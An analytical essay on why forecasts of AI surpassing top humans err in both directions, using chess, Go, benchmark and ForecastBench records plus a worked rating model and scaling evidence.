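Judged by ForecastBench, Cowen was too cautious by about 3 to 15 months and Silver by 9 to 14 years. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the best AI scored 68.8 on the benchmark's accuracy index, against 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people. But the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

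*The copier line* raises a different objection, that matching superforecasters on ForecastBench questions with a market price may require little more than staying close to that price. Of 527 forecasters shown the price, 442 did worse than it, and none clearly beat it.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that an AI relying on market prices will overreact whenever the market does. It reports that language models haven't equalled the company's forecasters in client work, though the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus's finding that professionals led bots by a large margin, which was true of the earlier seasons but not of those in 2026.

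Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In November, though, he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters were better than almost anyone had thought possible a year earlier, and that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

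### The record side by side

For forecasts given as a range of dates, the table shows the error from both ends. "Too early" means the forecaster expected the event before it happened. The October 2027 projection for top human performers is missing because it hasn't resolved.

| Forecast | Horizon | Outcome | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion | 1967 | 1997 by match, 2006 by rating | 30 to 39 years too early |
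| Kurzweil, 1990: computer chess champion | 1998 | 1997 by match, 2006 by rating | 1 year too late to 8 years too early |
| Hut, 1997: computers beat people at Go | about 2097 | 2016 to 2017 | about 80 years too late |
| Coulom and Bostrom, 2014: the same | about 2024 | 2016 to 2017 | 7 to 8 years too late |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists | 2021 | radiologists not replaced by August 2026 | at least 5 years too early, if replacement is the test |
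| AI researchers, 2016: best StarCraft players | 2020 | not by 2023 | at least 3 years too early |
| AI researchers, 2016: World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | none |
| AI researchers, 2016 and 2022: top Putnam competitors | 2051, then 2027 | 2025 | 26 years, then 2 years too late |
| AI researchers, 2016 and 2022: publishable theorems | 2066, then 2037 | 2026 at the latest | at least 40 years, then 11 years too late |
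| Superforecasters, 2022: olympiad gold | 2.3% chance by 2025 | July 2025 | a 1-in-43 event happened |
| Domain experts, 2022: olympiad gold | 8.6% chance by 2025 | July 2025 | a 1-in-12 event happened |
| 2025 survey: RE-Bench, where experts score 1 | 1.1 by end of 2025 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| 2025 survey: FrontierMath | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| Expert panel, 2025: 33% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | end of 2030 | soon after the survey | about 5 years too late |
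| Silver, 2025: AI matches top forecasters | 2035 to 2040 | July 2026 on ForecastBench | 9 to 14 years too late |
| Cowen, 2025: the same | late 2026 to late 2027 | July 2026 on ForecastBench | about 3 to 15 months too late |
| Bastani and colleagues, 2025: the same | November 2026 | July 2026 on ForecastBench | 4 months too late |

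## Why the last steps are misjudged

Forecasts of when machines would win were about 30 years too early in chess and about 80 years too late in Go, so general optimism or pessimism about computers can't explain both errors. The choice of measure can cause errors in either direction, even for a forecaster with perfect data on one machine.

### One machine on four measures

Suppose a million people play a game, and their ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 300. The best of them is rated 2925. A machine starts at 2100 and gains 200 points a year.

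| Time | Rating | Percentile | Rank | Expected score against the best player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2100 | 97.7 | 22,750 | 1% |
| 1.5 years | 2400 | 99.87 | 1,350 | 5% |
| 3 years | 2700 | 99.997 | 32 | 21% |
| 4.1 years | 2925 | 99.9999 | 1 | 50% |

The machine's rating rises in a straight line for three years, but other measures make its progress look uneven. Its percentile rises 2.1 points in the first 18 months and 0.13 in the next 18, so it seems to stall. Its rank seems to surge, from 22,750th to 32nd over the three years. People who only watch it play the champion see almost no wins for a year and a half, then a few, and then an even match.

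Percentile and rank can each be calculated from the other here, but people compare percentiles by subtracting and ranks by dividing. The same step therefore sounds tiny as a move from the 99.87th to the 99.997th percentile and enormous as a move from 1,350th to 32nd place.

Now put a forecaster at the 18-month mark, with the machine at 2400, and let them extend each measure in a straight line.

| Measure | Change in the first 18 months | Forecast time to reach the best player |
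|---|---|---|
| Rank or percentile | 21,400 places | about 1 month |
| Rating | 300 points | 2.6 years |
| Expected score against the best player | 3.8 points in 100 games | about 18 years |

Few people would draw the first or last of these lines, but many make the same arguments in words. Someone who says "It already beats 99.9 percent of players, so the champion is next" is making the one-month forecast, and someone who doubts this because "The champion still wins 19 games out of 20" is making the 18-year forecast.

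*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes the chess master David Levy as saying that until 1977 there seemed to be no point in playing a formal match against a program, because none was good enough. When CHESS 4.5 began doing well, he decided it was time to defend the human race. Programs had been gaining about 38 rating points a year on average since 1957, and they were now close enough for a match to be interesting.

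### What keeps a rating line straight

The example assumes that ratings rise by 200 points every year. A critic can fairly object that steady rating growth is only a pattern observed in chess, and that the next machine need not follow it. Evidence on computing power helps show when the pattern should hold.

*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes the rise in chess programs' ratings from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011 as "strikingly linear". It explains that each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine, but computers also got faster by a steady multiple. Programs could therefore look a roughly constant number of moves further each decade, and each extra move added a similar number of rating points.

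Thompson and colleagues found that, across 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. For 104 Go programs, the gain was 246 points, or 74 per doubling. Both are above the 30 to 60 points per doubling that Grace reported for chess. Computing power in chess grew by 38 percent a year, which at 73 points per doubling would account for 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained in a typical year.

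Tenfold compute adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about four. Bradley-Terry strength therefore grows roughly as compute to the power 0.6.

Historical data can't separate the effects of faster machines and better programs, because both improved together, but controlled experiments can. Several researchers have trained versions of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learns a game purely by playing itself, with different amounts of computing power. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found a consistent relationship between computing power and playing strength across board sizes in Hex. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that Elo rises with the logarithm of computing power in Connect Four and Pentago too. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the relationship is regular enough for developers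 to plan how much computing power to use to reach a chosen rating.

So the critic is right about time but less so about computing power. A rating rises steadily from year to year only while computing power keeps multiplying or the software keeps improving. At the chess rate, a machine that gains 200 points a year from hardware alone needs nearly seven times as much computing power each year as the year before. If its budget stops growing, its rating rises more slowly.

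The line also bends for any single program. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeatedly played Stockfish 8, a leading engine from 2016, against a copy with half the thinking time. The author started from a known rating of 3302 and worked down through twelve halvings, which the table groups in threes.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1903 to 2716 | 271 |
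| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2716 to 3030 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3030 to 3240 | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3240 to 3302 | 21 |

Individual steps are noisy. Some came from only 100 games, and draws probably hide part of the gain in the last row. But the drop from 271 to 21 is far too large to be noise.

The best humans belong in the second row. Stockfish went from 2439 to 2977 in three doublings. At the historical average of 73 points per doubling, that gain would have taken more than seven. A forecaster using that average would have greatly overestimated the hardware Stockfish needed to pass the best humans, and then underestimated the hardware it needed to get far beyond them.

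The historical trend in chess strength still looks straight because programmers kept replacing programs whose gains were flattening out. By the experiment's estimate, Stockfish 8 would have played at about Kasparov's level on a good home computer from 1997, when IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him. The engines actually available didn't reach that level on home computers until about 2006. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the variation in chess strength to computing power, but that share is probably too high, since newer programs also ran on faster machines.

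A rating line also has to level off at perfect play. In 9×9 Hex, a program trained on a single graphics card came close to perfect play in just under three hours. In games like Go, where the best humans are still far from perfect, a machine can pass them long before it reaches this limit.

Researchers have also found steady gains per tenfold increase in computing power outside games. Thompson and colleagues associate each tenfold increase with about a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error in three-day temperature forecasts. That trend can't continue forever either, because error can't fall below zero. Language models fit the pattern loosely, since scores on Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale also rise with the logarithm of training compute.

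### Money that arrives near the top

If computing power drives ratings, a sudden increase in spending on it should produce a sudden jump in ratings. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 75 times as many processors against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov, and that each of AlphaGo's processors was about 100 times better, which makes about 7,500 times as much computing power. The processor count is a rough conversion between very different chips, and they think it may be too low.

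Better chips were coming anyway, but the extra processors were a choice by a rich company. At the average rate for Go, a factor of 75 is worth about 460 Elo points, or five to six years of normal progress, since Go programs gained an average of 84 points a year. Coulom and Bostrom's forecasts were seven to eight years too late, so spending could explain most of their error. However, this comparison is with Deep Blue, and a comparison with the Go programs of 2014 would be better.

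Spending can fall again after a computer beats the human champion. Thompson and colleagues note that the cost of the hardware used for computer chess has dropped since 1997. This suggests that the prospect of beating the champion attracted spending above the trend before and after.

A forecaster who extends a trend from a neglected field will therefore predict too late a date if a large company takes an interest. Correcting the neglect produces only one jump, though, so a forecaster who extends the steep part of the curve will predict too early a date.

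### New methods

Computing power explains 49 percent of the variation in Go, compared with 88 percent in chess. The typical error around the fitted line is about twice as large in Go, at 396 points against 180. One reason is that Go programs switched to fundamentally different methods. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by sampling many possible continuations, and programs soon reached 1 dan on a small 9×9 board. Programmers later adopted neural networks.

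Forecasts based on data from before a new method arrives predict dates that are too late. Forecasts made just after it arrives can predict dates that are too early if they treat its first rapid gains as the normal pace.

The arrival of reasoning models in language AI is a recent test. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's time horizons fit an S-curve as well as they fit an exponential. An S-curve rises faster and faster up to a midpoint, then slows and levels off. Their fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, so the slowdown would already have begun.

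They explained the earlier growth as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model, which progressed fastest in late 2024, and one for reasoning, with a midpoint in June 2026. They also proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one levels off. An exponential trend can therefore come entirely from methods that each level off, but it lasts only as long as new ones keep arriving.

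Data from the rest of 2026 count against the single S-curve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for the best models of spring 2025. The midpoint of an S-curve is half its final height, so a curve with its midpoint there implied a limit of roughly four hours. By November 2026 METR was reporting horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks.

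The S-curve's much better fit was also weaker evidence than it looked. Ge and colleagues compared squared errors in the horizons themselves, which gives the few longest horizons nearly all the weight, while METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the errors weren't directly comparable, and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. Their curve failed, but their argument about methods still holds, because nobody can tell from a trend line whether the next method exists.

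### Human difficulty as a guide

People tend to assume that the skills humans take longest to learn will also take machines longest. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists this among the fallacies that have shaped AI forecasts from the beginning. It quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that it is far easier to make computers play checkers at an adult level than to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

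Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested the assumption on four exams. They gave 21 language models the same questions as students and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models. They then correlated these estimates with how hard the students had found the questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for both groups.

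| Exam | Correlation between human and model difficulty | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% |

The medical exam demands by far the most years of training, yet the difficulty of its questions for humans barely predicted their difficulty for models. This weak correlation is partly a ceiling effect. More than 90 percent of models solved three quarters of the medical questions, and nobody can rank the difficulty of questions that almost every model gets right. Harder questions might show closer agreement. But a forecaster reasoning from years of medical school would still have wrongly expected these models to fail.

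The mismatch on these exams was one-sided. On every exam, at most 1.3 percent of the questions in the easiest third for students were ones that most of the models got wrong.

The pattern is reversed on some word puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words that more than 80 percent of people found and that models missed more than 92 percent of the time, including "data" and "papa", which are obviously in the models' vocabulary.

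*The Shared Word* (2026), a newer test using Dutch word puzzles, suggests that difficulty for humans and difficulty for models are loosely related. Models generally did better on items that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers examined these items by hand and found no single cause for the difference.

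Forecasts based on how hard tasks are for people are too late for exams and competition mathematics, as with the 2016 survey's date for the Putnam, and too early for perception, physical skills and much of what people do without effort.

#### Working time

Human working time is a better guide to difficulty than intuition, at least for software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It estimates from the data how difficulty rises with human time, rather than assuming that every doubling of time adds the same difficulty.

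The usual assumption held up well over most of the range. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, though, the curve was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who watched AI cross the flat stretch would have seen its time horizon surge with little change in ability.

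The correction hardly changes the long-run trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability directly, without converting them back to time, the points were almost identical to METR's trend. They warn that the curve could be flat or steep again beyond the 30 hours that current tasks cover, and that nobody can know before testing. The human times are also uncertain, because METR typically has about four attempts per task and, for 29 percent of tasks, relies on an expert's value instead of successful timed runs.

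Their reanalysis also found that when one AI attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed 83 percent of the time. If the attempts were independent, that share would have been about 60 percent. An AI with a 10-hour horizon, meaning a 50 percent success rate on 10-hour tasks, is therefore closer to one that reliably does half of those tasks than to one that does each of them half the time.

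Working time has been a poor predictor of AI success on other kinds of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it barely predicted success on video tasks, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. The Remote Labor Index gave a similar result for freelance projects.

### Ceilings

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leading developer that multiplies its spending on computing power every year with a developer on a fixed budget that benefits only from better hardware and shared improvements in software. They prove that the gap between the two eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with an upper limit, so such a measure can hide the difference between them. On a measure without a limit, and under a mild condition on how it grows, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than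 the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

Elo ratings grow much faster than that. At the chess rate, a developer whose computing power grows three times as fast as a rival's pulls another 115 points ahead each year. Wins against human champions don't show this gap, because a program on a cheap phone already beats any human.

Accuracy on a benchmark behaves like the win rate. Fogelson and colleagues model an answer as a chain of steps, any of which can fail, with a failure rate that falls slowly as training compute grows. Under a standard estimate of that relationship, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Going from 90 to 95 percent correct therefore takes the same 90-fold increase as going from 95 to 97.5, or from 98 to 99. The model ignores changes in method, and real benchmarks contain questions of mixed difficulty, but it explains why equal multiples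 of compute produce smaller and smaller gains in accuracy.

Scores near a benchmark's ceiling can mislead a forecaster in either direction. Progress there looks like stagnation, so the predicted dates for harder tasks are too late. But if the machine scores 98 percent and the best human 99, the remaining gap looks trivial when it may be large, which would make the predicted date for matching that human too early.

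The same pattern appears in time horizons within a single dataset. Under METR's formula with a slope of 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 94 percent of four-minute tasks, and a model with a 27-hour horizon completes 99.8 percent. On four-hour tasks, the first model completes 20 percent and the second completes 87 percent.

Faulty questions can also create a false gap. If wrong official answers put a score of 100 percent out of reach, a forecaster who takes that score as the target will see a final gap that machines never close.

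### A top tier made of a few people

The best human in a small study is usually much weaker than the best human overall. If researchers looking for the top level in the million-player game test 100 randomly chosen players, the best of them will typically be rated about 2240. The machine that starts at 2100 passes that player after about eight months and the real champion after more than four years, so labeling the first event "top human performance" places that milestone three and a half years too early.

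Real studies recruit specialists, which reduces the error by an unknown amount. The Dutch puzzles show how easily the error arises, since three wrong human judgments on a puzzle are far from enough to show that nobody can solve it. The October 2027 forecast for passing top performers relied on even less evidence, with one person's score on each of two tests.

Because so few people are on the last steps, chance can make the estimates for those steps too high or too low. For example, the winning score at the 2026 informatics olympiad was low, so a machine outscored the best contestant sooner than it otherwise would have.

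### Opponents who adapt

Human experts have often never played anything like the machines they face, but they learn with experience. The strongest case is an amateur who won 14 of 15 games against KataGo by exploiting a weakness in its play. That score corresponds to a lead of about 460 Elo points over a program rated far above any human in ordinary games.

This is only one case, and it took another program to find the weakness. Chess players have had decades to study engines, and even the best players now have practically no chance against them in a match. Still, a first victory over an unprepared champion is weaker evidence of superiority than a long record against people who have studied the machine's games. Forecasts that treat the first win as proof of superiority can therefore be too early.

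Contest organisers also adapt by choosing problems that suit people better than machines, as those at Codeforces and AtCoder seem to have done. This slows a machine's measured progress but not its real progress.

### People who learn from the machines

The top level of human skill also changes over time. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations and compared the player's chance of winning after the move with the chance after KataGo's own choice.

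The quality of human Go play was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong Go programs in 2017. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves improved more than their familiar ones.

The researchers found several reasons to doubt that players improved only by memorising the machine's moves. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of those moves also rose. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although 99 percent of games had by then reached a sequence never seen before. Players also responded better even when an opponent had just departed from the machine's line.

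The timing alone can't prove that the programs caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

The change in chess was less dramatic. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions from games involving the 20 best players, the 20 best juniors and the 20 best seniors of each year from 1985 to 2021. Juniors improved abruptly around 1999, when home computers and the internet were spreading. The best players improved gradually from the mid-1990s, levelled off in the early 2010s, and did not jump after neural-network engines arrived. The top players' accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine, but any two quantities that rise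 over the same decades will correlate.

Improvement by the best humans probably has little effect on a forecast when the machine is improving quickly. The best human chess rating rose from 2720 in 1985 to 2872 at its later peaks, about 5 points a year, although ratings from different eras aren't strictly comparable. If the champion in the million-player game improved at that pace, the machine would catch up about six weeks later. A machine that started 450 points behind and gained only 38 a year would catch up about two years later.

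In Go, people improved only after AI had beaten them, so their improvement can't have delayed the first defeat. Learning from AI matters more for old human baselines. A score from before experts had AI to learn from may understate what they can do now, and a forecast based on it would then put the date when AI overtakes them too early.

### What a forecaster can do

The forecast date depends on which event the question is about. In a game without draws, a machine rated 100 points below the champion has about a 13 percent chance of winning a six-game match outright, and about a one-in-three chance of winning at least one of three such matches. A question that resolves when a machine wins any match should have an earlier date than one that resolves when a machine has the higher rating. In chess, Deep Blue's match win came nine years before Rybka's higher rating.

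It helps to convert the available results into ratings before extending any trend, and to test the machine with opponents or questions near its own level. For a machine rated 2400, 100 games against the champion give a rating with a standard error of about 83 points, compared with 35 for 100 games against equally rated opponents. If the machine has nearly maxed out every available test, a harder test helps more than a better-fitted curve.

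The best human's rating needs its own uncertainty range, which should reflect how many people took the test, how they were chosen, and whether the baseline was measured before they started using AI. If that rating is off by 100 points, the estimated date at which AI reaches it shifts by six months when AI gains 200 points a year, but by more than two and a half years when it gains 38.

The machine's rate of improvement deserves the widest range. At a steady 200 points a year, the machine at 2400 needs 2.6 years. If a large company enters the field or a new method doubles the rate, it needs 1.3 years. If computing budgets stop growing and the rate halves, it needs 5.3 years. A forecaster can assign probabilities to these cases by asking how much more money the field could absorb, how much of the recent gain came from a method that is still new, and whether the gain per doubling of computing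 power has begun to fall.

It also helps to write down in advance what to expect in each case over the next six months. At the steady pace, the machine's score against opponents rated 2500 should rise from 36 to 50 percent. Its score against the champion would rise only from about 5 to 8 percent, which would probably be too small a change to detect in a hundred games.
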